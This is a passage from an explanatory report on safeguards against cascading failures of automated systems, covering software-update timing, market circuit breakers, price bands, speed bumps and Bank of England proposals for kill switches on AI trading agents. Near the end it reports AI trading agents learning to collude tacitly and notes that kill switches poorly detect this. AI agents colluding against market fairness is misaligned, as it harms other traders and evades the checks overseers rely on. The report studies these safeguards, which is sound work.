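Delaying software updates also carries risk, so the CrowdStrike failure does not show that companies should simply install them more slowly. Microsoft released a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 14 March 2017. On 12 May, 59 days later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted British hospitals. Most of the victims could have avoided infection by installing the patch.

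The NotPetya attack in June 2017 shows that both fast and slow updating can be dangerous. The attackers hid malware in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, so companies that updated promptly installed it. It then spread partly through the same Windows flaw, which many companies still hadn't patched. The White House later estimated the damage at $10 billion.

AI adds to the pressure for speed because both attackers and defenders can use it to find flaws faster. In the final of a US government contest in August 2025, AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and repaired 43 of them, taking an average of 45 minutes per repair. Publishing a repair also helps attackers, who can locate the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software.

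A rough calculation shows how the best waiting time depends on the attackers. Suppose 1 in 10,000 updates would crash a company's systems, and a crash or a successful attack would cost $10 million. Suppose also that waiting an hour while others try the update catches nine in ten bad updates, and waiting a day catches them all. The table gives the expected loss per update.

| Wait before installing | Attack risk of 1 in 1,000 per day | Attack risk of 1 in 100 per day |
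|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One hour | $517 | $4,267 |
| One day | $10,000 | $100,000 |

An hour's wait is the best of the three options at the lower risk, but at the higher risk the company should install the update immediately and accept the occasional crash. So if AI helps attackers exploit flaws sooner, the safest delay becomes shorter. Companies would then have to rely more on testing updates quickly and on being able to undo them.

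### What carries over from markets

The three domains differ in ways that affect both how far a failure spreads and who can stop it.

| | Financial markets | Armed forces | Computer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | Exchanges can cancel some trades, but blockchains usually can't | Deaths and destruction are permanent | Owners can restore software, often slowly, but can't recover leaked secrets |
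| Central authority able to halt | The exchange, within its own market | A commander on each side, but nobody over both | The owner of each network, but nobody over the whole internet |
| Shared rules | Detailed trading rules that exchanges and regulators enforce | Laws of war, with weak enforcement between enemies | Common technical standards, which attackers exploit or ignore |
| Quality of data | Precise records of orders, though orders can mislead | Ambiguous sensor data, and many secret records | Detailed logs, though attackers can forge some data and owners publish little |
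| Presence of an adversary | Sometimes | Always, in war | Almost always |

The lesson about correlated error carries over most clearly. CrowdStrike's customers had outages at the same time because they ran the same program and received the same file, and armed forces that buy the same model could likewise share its mistakes. The value of independent checks also carries over, as Petrov's call to the radar operators and the Tornado's missing IFF reply both suggest.

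Feedback is well documented within computer networks, where AWS's engineers could trace it step by step. Feedback between armed forces is a plausible danger, but there is little direct evidence of it.

Of the lessons from financial markets, the one that applies least well to military systems and computer networks is that prices usually recover. Prices rebounded in 2010 partly because anyone who recognised the mistake could profit by buying. Computer failures don't create a similar opportunity to profit by correcting them, and a country that has lost a ship to a software error may retaliate even after the other side explains what happened.

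The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that military leaders should learn from the safeguards that financial regulators introduced after 2010. Enemies have no shared authority that could impose a halt on all of them. But each side can limit its own weapons without the other's consent, for example by requiring a person's approval after a battery has fired four times. An enemy who learns of the limit could send four decoys first. AWS doesn't face this problem when it limits how much capacity its own health checks can remove by mistake.

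## Tests of safeguards: pauses, limits, slower markets and kill switches

The earliest chance to stop a mistaken order is before it leaves the firm. Since 2011, the SEC's market access rule (Rule 15c3-5) has required brokers in the United States to check orders at this stage. Some brokers had previously let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name without checking them first, because checking would have slowed the orders.

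### Controls inside a firm

Under the rule, a broker's software must check every order and reject any that would put the customer over a credit limit or that appears to have the wrong price or size. The broker must control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify them each year.

A limit on order size catches a trader who types too many zeros, but not a program that repeats a normal-sized order too often. If a faulty program sells 100 shares at $50 a thousand times a second, each order is worth only $5,000, so a $1 million limit per order never stops it. A $10 million limit on the total position stops it after two seconds. Knight's 4 million trades in 2012 averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on order size would not have stopped them.

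A kill switch cancels all of a firm's standing orders and blocks new ones. Its advantage is that nobody has to know what went wrong before using it.

The evidence that these controls work is limited. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity* lists the checks that brokers added under the rule among recent improvements to the market. But firms rarely publish the orders they block, so the public record consists mostly of failures. Knight had a position limit that couldn't stop an order, and Citigroup had checks that blocked only part of the mistake. Both cases are evidence against badly built controls rather than controls in general. The clearest positive result is from Wang and Saxena's simulation, in which a loss limit and an automatic halt together kept agents from causing or deepening a crash.

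Stopping one firm's program can harm other traders. Official investigators of the 2010 crash found that many firms' trading systems had paused automatically because prices were moving too fast. Each pause was a sensible precaution for the firm, but together they removed many buyers, which helps explain why shares kept falling after futures had begun to recover.

A sudden stop can also leave the firm exposed. If a program has bought $10 million of futures and is partway through selling $10 million of shares to offset them, a kill switch that acts after $4 million of sales leaves $6 million of the futures unprotected. A 5 per cent fall would then cost the firm $300,000. A more selective switch would block only orders that increase the firm's risk and let the program finish selling, but it would have to calculate that risk correctly when something else has already gone wrong.

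### Price bands for a single share

The next safeguard is at the exchange. In June 2010, a month after the flash crash, the SEC approved trial trading pauses for individual shares. These started only after a share had traded at a bad price. In May 2012, the SEC approved a replacement, Limit Up-Limit Down, which prevents such trades, according to the agency's *Investor Bulletin*.

In the 1,200-share sale from the opening example, the last 400 shares sold for only $45.00 each once the market makers were gone.

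With a price band of 5 per cent around the recent average of $50.00, no trade can take place below $47.50. The order still sells the first 800 shares but can't reach the bids at $45.00, so the exchange offers the remaining 400 shares at $47.50. If other traders don't buy them within 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes and an auction then sets a new price.

| What happens to the last 400 shares | Price | Total the seller receives |
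|---|---|---|
| No price band | $45.00 | $57,494 |
| A buyer takes them within 15 seconds | $47.50 | $58,494 |
| Pause, and the auction price is near the old one | $49.98 | $59,486 |
| Pause, and bad news arrives before the auction | $44.00 | $57,094 |

The band helps if the fall was a mistake. In the last row, there was a good reason to sell, and the pause costs the seller another $400.

The band can also block trades for long periods without starting a pause. Suppose the band for a rarely traded share runs from $9 to $11, the best bid is $8.90 and the best offer is $10.20. Nobody can sell at $8.90, but this doesn't count as being at the limit, so the 15-second clock doesn't start and the situation can continue indefinitely.

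The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Long-Lasting Straddle States* (2017) counted an average of 141 straddle states a day that lasted at least five minutes, about five times the number of pauses. Almost 14 per cent of these straddle states lasted five hours or more, most of a trading day. The primary exchange could have declared a pause to end a straddle state but never had.

This is probably less serious than it sounds, because the spells were most common in the shares of small, thinly traded companies, where the gap between bids and offers is often wide anyway. In 39 per cent of the long spells, the gap was wider than the whole band, which means the band was too narrow for the share.

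### The morning of 24 August 2015

Limit Up-Limit Down had its first severe test on a Monday morning when share prices were falling around the world. SEC staff report, in a note reprinted in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, that the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 opened 5.2 per cent below its Friday close. It was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35 and had recovered past its opening price by 9:40. More than a fifth of the companies in the index fell by at least 10 per cent in the first 15 minutes.

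Buyers were scarce. For the largest companies, displayed offers to buy and sell near the current price were more than 70 per cent below normal, while trading volume was more than five times normal. For exchange-traded funds, which investors buy and sell like shares, displayed offers were down by more than 90 per cent.

The price bands did little to protect the shares of some of the largest companies. Six of these shares fell more than 20 per cent below Friday's close soon after they opened, but trading paused in only one. One reason is that the band moves with the opening price and, at that time, was twice its usual width until 9:45. A share that closed at $100 on Friday and opened at $88 could fall to $79.20, almost 21 per cent below Friday's close, without leaving a 10 per cent band.

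Funds had the opposite problem. Of the 1,278 pauses that day, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. That is an average of more than three pauses each, so trading in many funds must have paused, resumed and paused again.

Part of the explanation is that a market maker usually decides what to bid for a fund by adding up the prices of the shares the fund owns. If those shares are worth $100 and the market maker can sell them at that price, bidding $99.90 for the fund is fairly safe. That morning, the New York Stock Exchange opened many shares late because its staff handle difficult openings partly by hand. By 9:35 it had opened trading in only 38 per cent of the S&P 500 companies listed there. A market maker who can't price or sell a large part of a fund's holdings has good reason to bid far less,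 or nothing, and pausing trading in the fund for five minutes doesn't solve that problem.

Late openings can't fully explain the volatility, however. InvestmentNews points out that a large fund tracking the Nasdaq 100 was also extremely volatile, although every Nasdaq share had opened on time.

Most pauses had happened in shares with no trade at the opening, so the exchanges later changed how they set the first price band of the day for those shares. Pauses in them then became less common, but the SEC's 2017 analysis found that long spells with an unusable bid or offer became more common. The new rule seems to have caused both changes.

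### Market-wide halts

A pause in one share leaves the rest of the market open, so the United States also has a halt that covers all shares and share options. Bloomberg's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* (2020) traces the idea to the Brady Commission's 1988 report on the 1987 crash. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13 per cent fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. The two 15-minute halts don't apply from 3:25 pm.

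On 24 August 2015 the halt didn't start, although S&P 500 futures had fallen 7 per cent and the largest fund had fallen even further. The official index was down only 5.2 per cent because it used Friday's prices for shares that hadn't yet opened on their home exchange. For example, if every share is down 8 per cent but a third of the index by value hasn't opened, the index shows a fall of 5.3 per cent.

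So this safeguard, like the programs it is meant to protect against, acts on data that may be out of date. It is hard to say whether the missed halt did any harm, because prices were recovering within minutes and a 15-minute stop might have interrupted the recovery.

The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The timeline below is from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges prepared at the SEC's request with advice from large trading and investment firms.

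| Date | Time the halt began | What happened after trading resumed | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | A partial recovery, then a further fall | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | A partial recovery, then a further fall | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am | Lower prices, a recovery, then a late fall | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | A further fall, then a strong recovery | 5.2% |

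The Working Group concluded that the halts appear to have calmed the market without causing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, a paper by the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, reaches a similar view from detailed trading data. It finds that after the halts, on average, returns became steadier, selling pressure eased and prices became more informative. It also reports lower trading costs, although Investment Executive notes that the gap between bids and asks widened.

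This evidence is encouraging but modest. Exchanges wrote or sponsored both assessments of their own rule. Prices might have steadied on those four days without a halt, and nobody can check. The falls also had a real cause, so they weren't flash crashes, and a halt that gives people time to absorb news may do less to stop a cascade among programs.

One clear problem was the 5 per cent overnight price limit on share futures, which they reached before three of the four halts. Anyone who wanted to sell at a lower price had to wait until morning, which probably added to the rush at the opening. The futures exchange has since widened the overnight limit to 7 per cent. After a halt, it also now reopens futures five minutes before shares, so that traders have a reference price.

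### Can an approaching halt speed up selling?

On 4 January 2016 China introduced its own trading halt. If the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5 per cent, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and at 7 per cent it stopped for the day. The index reached both thresholds that day and again on 7 January. On the 7th it reached the second threshold within about two minutes of reopening, and trading lasted less than 15 minutes in total. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

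People who fear they will soon be unable to sell have a reason to sell at once, which is known as the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this can happen even when every investor is rational. The key investors in the model have borrowed to buy shares, and can safely hold a large position only while they can reduce it quickly.

In a simplified example, a fund has $1 million of its own money. While the market is open, it expects to be able to sell before losing more than 5 per cent, so it can hold $20 million of shares. If it could not sell until the next morning, it might lose 25 per cent, so it could safely hold only $4 million. It normally has until the close to sell the other $16 million of shares. When an early closure looks likely, it and similar funds must sell those shares immediately. The selling pushes the index towards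 the threshold, which makes the closure more likely.

In their model, having a halt in place makes prices more volatile as they approach the threshold and more likely to reach it. Traders sell more for each further cent of decline, which means the loop gain is higher.

China's thresholds were well suited to this mechanism because only two percentage points separated a short pause from a closure. When trading resumed after a pause, the market was already close to the closure threshold. Something similar happened in the United States on 27 October 1997. Trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow Jones index had fallen 350 points. When trading resumed, the index fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which closed the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group cites the industry's experience with triggers that were too low as a reason not to reduce today's first threshold to 5 per cent.

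Neither episode proves that the halt caused the extra selling. Chinese investors were also worried about a falling currency and the end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so prices might have dropped a long way even without a halt.

The World Federation of Exchanges found no magnet effect in March 2020. Traders tended to hold back from aggressive selling just before the halts. This is weaker evidence against the model than it seems, because the American halt lasted 15 minutes and the next threshold was six percentage points away, so borrowers had much less to fear. The test was also limited because three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, one after a single second, which left traders little time to react to an approaching threshold. Only the halt on 18 March followed a long approach to the threshold.

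### Trapped sellers and deliberate halts

A halt blocks all sellers, including investors who need cash for an unrelated reason. A 15-minute halt is a small burden for most people, but a pension fund that has to meet a margin call within the hour may have to sell something else, which moves the selling to markets that are still open. On 6 May 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in many shares while other exchanges carried on, and orders went to order books with fewer bids. American pauses now apply to a share on all US exchanges at once, but investors can still sell a related asset abroad or a cryptocurrency.

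An attacker might also want to cause a halt, to profit from a fund or an option that depends on the share and keeps trading. In the worked example, the first 800 shares sold for $506 less than they would have brought at $50.00. If nobody bought the rest at $47.50 within 15 seconds, an attacker could halt trading in the share for about $500. In a well-known company, market makers would almost certainly buy at $47.50 before the 15 seconds were up, so the danger is mainly in shares that few people watch.

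Halting the whole American market would be far harder. The 2013 hoax about explosions at the White House moved share prices by about 1 per cent, well short of the 7 per cent fall that triggers a halt. But a smaller shock would be enough on a day when prices had already fallen. On the morning of 7 April 2025, the S&P 500 was down more than 4 per cent when a false headline about tariffs sent it up. Equally believable false bad news would have needed to push it down less than three more percentage points to trigger a halt.

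A corrupted index could do the same without moving any prices, so the calculation of the S&P 500 is part of the attack surface. The MWCB Working Group recommended that a separate organisation maintain an independent calculation. Its aim was reliability, but the second calculation would also make tampering harder, provided it used different data.

Firms' own limits may be easier targets. If a rival learns that a market maker's software stops trading after losing $1 million in a day, it can remove that competitor by causing the loss. This is like locking an employee out of an account by typing wrong passwords. Firms can make the attack harder by keeping their thresholds secret and reducing trading in steps rather than all at once.

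### Speed bumps and batch auctions

All these measures interrupt trading that has already gone wrong. Another approach changes the market so that being a few microseconds faster is worth less. The US exchange IEX runs incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds.

IEX lets its own software adjust certain standing orders without the delay, because if everything were delayed equally, the same firms would still be first. Suppose an investor is offering shares at the midpoint between the best bid and ask, currently $50.01. Prices rise elsewhere and the midpoint becomes $50.04. A fast firm sends an order to buy at the old price, but while the order travels through the fibre, IEX raises the investor's offer to $50.04, so the firm can no longer make 3 cents a share.

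Some exchanges delay only the traders who accept standing offers, so market makers can still cancel immediately. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of this kind, lasting one to three milliseconds. This protects market makers on Alpha but can harm others. When a large buyer splits an order among several exchanges, a market maker on Alpha can see the other parts trade and cancel its offer before the last part arrives.

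Researchers disagree about whether this design raised trading costs across the wider market. *The Value of a Millisecond* (2017), by Haoming Chen, Sean Foley, Michael Goldstein and Thomas Ruf, found that it did. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (2018), a Bank of Canada paper by Anderson and colleagues, found no effect. Alpha changed its fees when it introduced the delay, which makes the delay's effect hard to isolate. In 2020 the SEC rejected a similar one-sided delay at the exchange Cboe EDGA because Cboe hadn't shown that treating the two kinds of trader differently was fair.

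Frequent batch auctions, proposed by Budish and colleagues, would remove the reward for being fastest more completely by filling all the orders from each short interval at one price. Cboe runs such auctions in Europe, each lasting up to a tenth of a second. Traders there can still use ordinary continuous exchanges, however, so researchers can't tell from these auctions what would happen if the whole market used them. Taiwan's main stock exchange used to fill all ordinary orders in batches, about every five seconds in the system's last years. It switched to continuous trading in March 2020, the month of the pandemic crash, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the switch from those of the crash.

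Batching would probably prevent many of the briefest crashes. In the opening example, the price recovered after a tenth of a second, so a single auction might well have combined the seller's order with the returning bids. Batching doesn't by itself lower the loop gain, so it would slow a longer cascade without stopping it. A chain of 42 rounds that takes 42 milliseconds in a continuous market would take about four seconds with batching, which is enough time for an automatic halt to respond but not for a person.

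Slowing the market also does not stop false information from moving prices. If ten firms read a hoax and all sell in the same auction, the price still falls, even though none of them gains by being faster.

A tenth of a second is long enough for a quick automatic check. When microseconds decide who trades first, a firm that stops to check a headline loses the race. With a batch auction, every firm could confirm the digital signature on a press release and still trade at the same price as its rivals. Slowing the market and authenticating news therefore work better together.

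Even so, a signature proves only where a message came from. It would not have stopped either of the most famous hoaxes, because the Emulex release went out through a genuine distributor and the White House report came from the Associated Press's real account. Stronger checks, such as waiting for the company to comment or averaging a price over an hour, take far longer than any batch auction that exchanges are likely to adopt. They also delay the response to true news, so firms that use them will still sometimes lose money to firms that don't.

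### Official proposals for AI agents

The Bank of England is considering whether AI agents need safeguards of their own. In her June 2026 speech, Breeden raised the possibility of guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. This was a research question that Project Logos could help answer, and she gave no thresholds. She also asked whether agents' goals could include public policy aims, so that an agent would avoid making a crisis worse even if it could profit from doing so.

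Breeden said that relying on a human in the loop for every action is "unlikely to be realistic". A person who spends ten seconds on each order can approve 2,880 in an eight-hour day, while a program that sends 100 orders a second produces that many in about 29 seconds. People can still approve unusual or very large orders, but software must first identify them.

Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, called more directly for an AI kill switch before new rules, according to Popowicz (2026) in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. On the same day, Harding (2026), in *Enhanced AI testing trumps regulation, says Bank of England governor*, described his view that people must understand and control powerful AI systems before turning to regulation.

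Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, had discussed the same problem at the level of the firm in *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), which considered how trading firms' use of AI might threaten financial stability. According to a summary by the law firm Ashurst, he was concerned that an algorithm with flawed training can behave unpredictably, and that a sudden market change can make it fail. He thought that, for the time being, firms needed internal stop limits and human oversight, including kill switches.

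By November 2026 Hall was also warning that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*. Kill switches are poorly suited to stopping collusion. The programs that Dou, Goldstein and Ji tested kept their profits high by learning, without any agreement, to trade less aggressively against one another. None was malfunctioning, so a firm would have had little reason to switch its own program off.

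The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published later that month, says recent incidents have shown that both single agents and groups of agents are hard to control. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee still sees limited use of agents in the most important financial functions, but wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. Firms would also have to establish which system started a transaction, on whose behalf and with what permission.

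The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that most participants saw no need yet for detailed rules specific to AI. The participating firms had an obvious interest in saying so, but their argument has some merit, since a position limit works the same way whether a language model or a person sends the order. The Treasury Select Committee has asked the Bank and the FCA for more work on agents in payments and markets, according to the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

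A kill switch that stopped only AI agents would be hard to build because the exchange would have to know which orders came from them. European rules already require firms to label the algorithm behind an order, but each firm chooses its own labels, so the exchange can't tell from them whether 50 firms are using the same language model. An order that a person approves on a model's advice would presumably carry no algorithm label.

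The switch could also cause the crash it was meant to stop. If the market makers in the opening example were AI agents, stopping them all at once would thin the order book as their cancellations did. Halting the whole market avoids this because it stops the sellers too, but every other trader has to wait while someone works out what the agents got wrong.
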